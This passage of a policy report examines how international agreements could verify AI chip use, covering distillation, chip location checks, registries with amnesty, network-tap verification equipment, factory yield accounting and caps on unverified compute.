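It is even less clear how much distillation helped. Mahmood concedes that the effect is hard to estimate, but suggests that it may explain why Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones. A steady lag could also result from learning through published research or from a constant shortage of chips. The White House memo acknowledged that distilled models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But a Reuters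 report in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model. If that is right, Z.AI had been relying on distillation.

If the accusations are true, capability moved from one set of chips to another, even though the two sets stayed separate. The chips running Claude would have passed a location check, and a workload check would have shown ordinary inference. Anthropic says it identified the companies mainly from information attached to their requests.

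### Research findings and staff experience

A developer can also use verified chips to find out which training methods work, then apply those methods on unverified ones. DeepSeek published many of its methods, and CSIS notes that researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of the results. An inspector who re-runs part of a training job might see the method but wouldn't learn who else had read about it.

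Findings are especially valuable to a group with few chips. Mahmood notes that research and experiments use most of the computing power at many leading developers. A group that receives the findings can skip much of that work, including the failed attempts.

Research limits like those in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would at least make open publication risky, but they would be hard to enforce inside a military laboratory.

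Staff experience is even harder to control. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose engineers had learned to run large groups of chips efficiently for automated trading. CSIS considers this background an important reason for DeepSeek's success. A chip's records would not show that an engineer had changed jobs or given advice, and an agreement could hardly forbid people from using what they know.

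Trade-secret law covers a narrower problem. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking more than two thousand pages of documents, some of which described how Google ran its AI data centres. Ding had written to a Chinese chat group that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Mahmood acknowledges that trade secrets, unlike weights, often take considerable work to apply. Experience with one kind of chip also often takes considerable work to apply to another, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train R2 on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's.

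### Work that a small pool still can't do

Training leading models and doing large-scale research still require many chips. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI's delayed model has about 3 trillion parameters, and the new US limits on rented chips could push its release into 2027. These accounts come from unnamed people, and the companies may want the limits relaxed, but the accounts fit the other signs of a shortage in China.

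The compute used in a final training run can understate how much this work requires. DeepSeek-V3's final run took 2.79 million H800-hours, which 1,000 chips could complete in about four months. But CSIS cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation. That many H800s could finish the run in little more than two days, though some of the 50,000 were weaker chips. DeepSeek also needed chips for experiments, for other models and to serve its users.

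A group that can only copy models also depends on others for improvements. It can adapt a copied model to military documents, but it can't produce a much better one without more computing power, and its copy falls behind as the leading developers improve theirs. Running a model can strain a small pool too. Under the assumptions above, a state that wanted a million AI agents to do research around the clock would need 37,000 chips, which is most of a pool of 50,000 and far more than a pool of 5,000 could supply. Even so, the two pools may achieve more together than the smaller could alone.

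## Reducing the unverified remainder

A negotiator can reduce the unverified remainder by making more of a country's chips verifiable or finding better evidence of how many chips the country has. Better evidence matters because a state with few hidden chips gets no credit for having so few until someone can rule out a larger number. The table lists five measures in roughly the order a negotiator could use them.

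| Measure | Chips it reaches | Access it needs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on new exports | Future imports and future diversions | Replies from the chips over the internet | Domestic chips and those already smuggled |
| Registration, with an amnesty | Any chip whose owner comes forward | Owners' records and visits to count chips | Chips that owners want to keep secret |
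| Equipment outside the chip | Any chip at a known site, including domestic ones | A permanent presence in the data centre | Unknown sites |
| Factory accounting | New domestic chips | Production records and entry to factories | Older chips and errors in the count |
| Searches for undeclared sites | Any large group of chips | None for satellite images, entry at short notice for inspections | Small or ordinary-looking sites |

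### Location checks on new exports

In October 2026 CSET published a comparison of location checks, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team considered physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation can use satellite positioning, the networks a chip connects to, or "pings", which time a chip's replies to trusted servers. Only physical inspections and pings met all four of the team's criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

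The team then compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is plausible because a ping costs almost nothing once the servers exist, while an inspector has to travel to the site again for every new check. At the earlier estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers, covering 3 million exported chips would cost roughly $1 to $4 per chip each year. Feldgoise and colleagues still want inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

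The verification technology is close to ready. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that software-only location verification seemed feasible and relatively cheap. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* offers a set of checks that policymakers could put in place in about a year.

Feldgoise acknowledged that pings have serious limitations. With any such system, a chip that stops replying may be broken or offline rather than in China. Suppose smugglers divert 5,000 of a million exported chips, and 2% of the others stop replying for innocent reasons. Investigators would then have about 25,000 unresponsive chips to explain, only a fifth of them diverted. They could start with whole racks that stopped replying together, but they would still need staff, and Transformer describes the resources of BIS, the agency responsible, as extremely constrained.

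Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a secret key, which could be stolen. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

Feldgoise expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but told Tavenner that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling this would deter. At the median rate for 2025, smugglers bring in 480,000 H100e a year, while Huawei's output for 2026 is about 880,000. If location checks halved smuggling, the yearly growth in unverified compute from these two sources would fall by 18%, from 1.36 million to 1.12 million H100e. That is a worthwhile gain for a cheap measure, but unverified compute would keep growing.

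### Registration and an amnesty

An inventory of existing chips could cover the domestic and smuggled chips that location checks miss. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that owners report their chips, inspectors visit the data centres to count them, and security cameras then show whether any leave. This needs no new technology, and MIRI, in its 2026 *Summary* of that paper, expects that such visits could start almost immediately, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear arms treaty.

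IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central chip registry. Such a register would also help to estimate how many chips are missing. Nvidia can work out how many it has sold, so if owners everywhere registered theirs, an inspector could calculate

missing = sold − confirmed outside China − registered in China − confirmed as scrapped.

Suppose Nvidia had sold 10 million chips, of which inspectors had confirmed 9 million abroad, Chinese owners had registered 600,000, and 100,000 had been scrapped. At most 300,000 unaccounted-for chips could then be in China. Nvidia did this calculation for one company when it looked for Megaspeed's chips and could not account for 50,000 of them. Doing it worldwide would avoid having to guess detection rates, but the count would have to be very accurate. If inspectors overcounted the chips abroad by 1%, their estimate of missing chips would be 90,000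 too low. The method also wouldn't work for Huawei's chips unless Huawei opened its sales records.

Owners of smuggled chips are unlikely to register them if they expect confiscation or prosecution. An amnesty would let them declare the chips by a certain date without penalty, in return for accepting checks from then on. An owner gains from declaring if

*b* + *pL* > *v*,

where *b* is the value of legal status, including repairs and software support, *p* is the chance that inspectors would otherwise find the chip, *L* is the loss if they do, and *v* is the value of keeping the chip's work private. Suppose *b* is $3,000, *p* is 10% and *L* is the chip's full price of $30,000. The left side is then $6,000. An online shop with little to hide would declare its chips, and a weapons laboratory would not. An amnesty would therefore mostly bring in the chips that worry inspectors least.

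The number of declarations would also be hard to interpret, because it would not show how many smuggled chips were still undeclared. If owners declared 530,000 H100e of smuggled chips, about 130,000 would remain undeclared under Epoch AI's median estimate, but more than a million would under its upper estimate.

Washington might see an amnesty as a reward for breaking its laws. It could weaken prosecutions such as the Supermicro case, and buyers might keep smuggling in the hope of another amnesty. Excluding chips made after the announcement would reduce that risk. Beijing would have to acknowledge the smuggling and hand over a list of its computing sites, which an adversary could use for sanctions or, in a war, for targeting.

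One compromise is a sealed register. Owners would give inspectors only a hash of each entry, which is a short code calculated from the entry. The hash doesn't reveal the entry, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the entry later. Inspectors would choose hashes at random, and the owners would reveal those entries and allow a visit. This keeps most of the addresses secret, but it reveals the total number of entries and can't show that an owner registered every chip.

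### Verification equipment outside the chip

Checking what registered chips do is harder when a rival's company designed them. Equipment attached to the data centre's cables could do this without any change to the chips, so it could cover Huawei's Ascends as well as Nvidia's products. The most detailed recent plan is Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI. It works as follows:

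1. Network taps copy the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, and calculate hashes of it. The Verifier receives only the hashes.
2. The Prover keeps the data, along with a record of the work it came from.
3. The Verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the Prover has to produce the matching data inside an isolated room at the data centre.
4. At least three separate computer systems in that room re-run the work. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier another and a third party the last. They release a result only if they agree.

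Cankaya claims that the two governments don't need a chip that they both trust. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for nuclear inspections, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that even an electron microscope can hardly detect. In Cankaya's design, each side relies on its own computers and compares the results. Both sides need to inspect only simple parts without any logic, such as splitters made of fused glass fibre, which send the same light signal to both sides.

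The argument is convincing within its scope, but it shifts much of the burden from chip design to physical security. Someone has to guard the cables, control who enters, and make sure no data leaves by another route. Cankaya assumes continuous physical monitoring and leaves the secure installation of the system for later work.

Random sampling keeps the checking manageable, by the same arithmetic as in Shavit's inspections. The first two columns below give Cankaya's figures, at 95% confidence, for the share of the Prover's records that could still be false. The third converts that share into computing capacity for a stock of 2.9 million H100e, assuming that every record covers the same amount of work and that checks never miss a false record.

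| Checks, all passed | False share could still be up to | Equivalent capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 86,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 29,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 8,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 2,900 |

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the stock. Three hundred checks would reduce the possible false work to about the tolerable remainder for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and 3,000 would reduce it to a tenth of that.

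Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange far more data. Scher and Thiergart suggest avoiding this problem by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. At the inference rate calculated earlier for DeepSeek's V3, 128 chips would produce less than 1 megabyte of text per second, so a limit of 10 megabytes per second would be more than enough for inference. At that speed, sending one full set of updates for V3's 671 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 37 hours, but ordinary training needs such exchanges many times an hour. The limit would still need a safety margin, because compressing the updates a hundredfold would cut the time to 22 minutes.

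Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a million H100s at about $31,000 each, 1% would be about $310 million. Nobody has yet built the whole system, and parts of it are still research problems. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot with taps on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around such equipment until the research has progressed substantially.

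Like any monitoring device, the equipment can't find data centres that inspectors don't know about. Cankaya accepts that this problem is very important, but treats it as outside the design's scope.

### Accounting at chip factories and memory makers

Factory accounting can show whether a country has made more chips than it has declared. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they compare the material that enters a plant with the material that leaves. For a chip factory, the balance over a year is

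unexplained chips = expected output − recorded shipments − increase in stock.

The factory in the earlier example processes 10,000 wafers a month and should make about 2.35 million chips a year if 35% of its dies work. Suppose it recorded shipping 2.15 million chips and adding 50,000 to its warehouse. About 150,000 chips are unexplained, equal to 75,000 H100e if each is half as fast as an H100.

The gap may only reflect a wrong estimate of the yield.

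| Actual yield | Expected chips | Unexplained chips |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2.15 million | None (50,000 fewer than recorded) |
| 35% | 2.35 million | 150,000 |
| 38% | 2.55 million | 350,000 |

Each percentage point of yield changes the result by about 67,000 chips, or 34,000 H100e. A one-point error at a single factory could therefore hide more than 29,000 H100e, the tolerable remainder for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

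A persistent error also matters more than a random one. If an inspector's monthly estimates are each off by about a percentage point in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the uncertainty for the year is about 10,000 H100e. If the estimates are always a point too low, the uncounted chips pass 100,000 H100e within three years. The best remedy is to count the dies. Factories test them, so inspectors with access to the test results and the rejected dies wouldn't have to infer the yield. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted one by one and can carry serial numbers.

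Memory makers provide a second balance that doesn't depend on the yield of the logic dies. Suppose a packaging plant receives 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, spoils 3% of them, and puts eight on each chip. It should produce 242,500 chips, so if it reports 220,000, the memory for 22,500 chips is unaccounted for. This check works only for chips that use high-bandwidth memory, and about half of Huawei's output in 2026 doesn't. Inspectors would also have to count stockpiled and smuggled memory, or the balance would start from the wrong total.

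Trade records can reveal similar gaps without access to any factory, as Juniewicz found for servers going from Malaysia to China.

China would probably resist factory accounting more than a count of imported chips. Yields and production plans are commercial secrets, and Chinese chipmakers could fear that the United States would use them to design tighter export controls. The accounts would also be reliable only from the day inspectors arrived, because figures for earlier production would depend on the factory's own records.

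### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellite images can reveal large sites without anyone's permission. Huawei's data centre at Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e. At that rate, a cluster of 145,000 H100e would need about 300 megawatts, which would be hard to overlook. A cluster of 29,000 would need about 60 megawatts and could look like an ordinary data centre. The 290 H100e that could complete 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would need only 0.6 megawatts. Images and electricity records therefore work best for the largest thresholds, and even then they mostly help inspectors decide where to ask questions.

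Supplier records can connect chips to particular buyers. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Kondi also mapped the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. Such records are good leads, but inspectors still need a right of entry to find out what is in a building.

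Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verification system can rely mainly on searches for secret data centres. They would monitor both data centres and chips, but expect tracking chips to be more reliable. They point out that hidden sites may be difficult to detect, and that developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. The chip supply chain, by contrast, runs through a small number of companies. MIRI adds that watching only large data centres would give a cheating state a reason to spread its training over smaller ones.

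Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, mainly because they rely on people rather than images. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could each help find hidden sites and violations at declared ones, and none depends on new technology. They treat satellite images and open sources as weaker supplements. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, since Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective.

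How much a whistleblower programme adds depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. If 200 people know, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in any year, the chance of at least one report within three years is 95%. If each person's yearly chance is only 0.05%, because the staff are more loyal or more frightened, the chance of a report falls to 26%. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of such programmes unclear.

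Several imperfect methods can provide useful evidence together. If four independent methods each have a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, there is a 76% chance that at least one will find it. An inspector who initially thought a hidden site was 20% likely should lower that estimate to about 6% if all four find nothing. However, the methods are rarely fully independent, and a state that deceives one may deceive others in the same way.

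### The MIRI proposal's rules on chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require most of these measures. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies in the member countries would locate existing chips using mandatory reports, supply-chain records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. Owners would have to move any cluster above 16 H100e into a monitored facility. Authorities would track new chips from production onwards so that none went missing.

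At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. They would start by determining whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Meanwhile, the parties would develop tamper-resistant features for the chips, which would allow a wider range of uses with fewer inspections.

This approach makes violations much easier to prove. An inspector who found 5,000 chips in an unlisted building wouldn't need to know what the chips had been used for, because keeping them there would itself break the rules. Armed forces that kept a secret reserve of chips would violate the treaty merely by owning it.

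The limit on cluster size doesn't limit the national total, so 18 permitted clusters working together could still complete a forbidden run. The parties would need to count small clusters too, or show that their owners could not combine them. A larger obstacle is the lack of political will to adopt the agreement, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge, though they believe it would work technically if governments adopted it today.

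### A cap on unverified compute

A less ambitious agreement could accept some unverified chips and limit their number. To test such terms, suppose a buyer starts with 2.9 million H100e, all unverified. It cooperates fully on 2.8 million but secretly keeps 100,000 for its armed forces. At the speed assumed earlier, the hidden reserve could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 145 days.

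The cap should cover everything that inspectors can't check:

declared military reserve + small clusters + upper limit on hidden chips ≤ *F* / (*sT*).

For a threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a period of 100 days, the right-hand side is 145,000 H100e. The parties might allow 50,000 for a declared military reserve, which inspectors could count but not monitor, and 20,000 for small clusters. That would leave 75,000 for chips that might be hidden. A declared reserve gives the army less reason to keep a secret one, but the army could still have both.

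The buyer with 100,000 hidden chips breaks this cap, but whether it passes inspection depends on the standard of proof. It passes if inspectors go by their best guess and that guess is 40,000, but it should usually fail if they require 95% confidence that the number is below 75,000. An honest buyer would also fail at first, because the range for smuggled chips alone is more than a million H100e wide. The strict standard therefore gives an honest buyer a reason to open its records and factories, but certifying compliance may take years.

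### Access that grows as the remainder shrinks

An exporter could release more chips as the upper estimate of unverified compute falls. For example:

| Upper estimate of unverified compute (H100e) | Verified chips released at this stage |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 300,000 |
| 300,000 | 600,000 |

The test buyer could pass every stage, because its secret reserve of 100,000 chips is smaller than the last limit. It would keep that reserve and receive a million new chips. But inspectors would now cover the other 2.8 million, and a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days instead of one. Displacement would also matter less, because most of the domestic chips that the imports freed from commercial work would be verified. These terms reduce the danger even if the buyer cheats, although they don't rule out a secret run.

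The stages need to be based on the current estimate of the unverified remainder rather than on the number of chips verified so far, because unverified new production could quickly undo the progress. At its 2026 rate, Huawei makes about 145,000 H100e every two months.

The terms also depend on the buyer wanting the chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that the decision to sell H200s doesn't appear to have changed China's push to build its own AI hardware and software. Beijing has left hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which suggests it would not open its factories to get more. A seller may have to offer better chips, which would be more dangerous if the deal failed.

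The seller could keep some leverage after delivery. Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests offline licensing to enforce restrictions on who uses a chip and where, as well as limits on how fast chips can communicate. If the licences expired, the seller could refuse to renew them when the buyer broke its promises. Some of these mechanisms may need years of research before they are secure, and the playbook recommends that BIS consider introducing requirements in stages. China's regulator already suspects a kill switch, and a Chinese buyer might well see an expiring licence as one.

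Washington would also have to settle on a policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and calls a middle path more likely than either. Graduated access would need elements of both, because an offer of more chips is worth little to a buyer who can smuggle them.

### Claims limited to what inspectors have covered

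If the parties can agree on neither a cap nor a schedule, they can at least limit their claims to what the evidence supports. A useful statement would give the number of listed chips, the period covered, the checks performed, and the estimated range for all other chips. For a million verified imports in China, it might read: "Inspectors found no forbidden training on 1 million listed H100e between January and June. Other chips in the country total 1.7 million to 4.7 million H100e, and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than two days if their owner combined them."

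The statement keeps the seller's government from treating a clean result on imports as evidence about the army, but it does not restrain the buyer with a secret reserve. If inspectors later discovered the 100,000 hidden chips, the finding about the listed ones would still be true, and nobody who had read the statement's second sentence could say that the finding had ruled out such a reserve.
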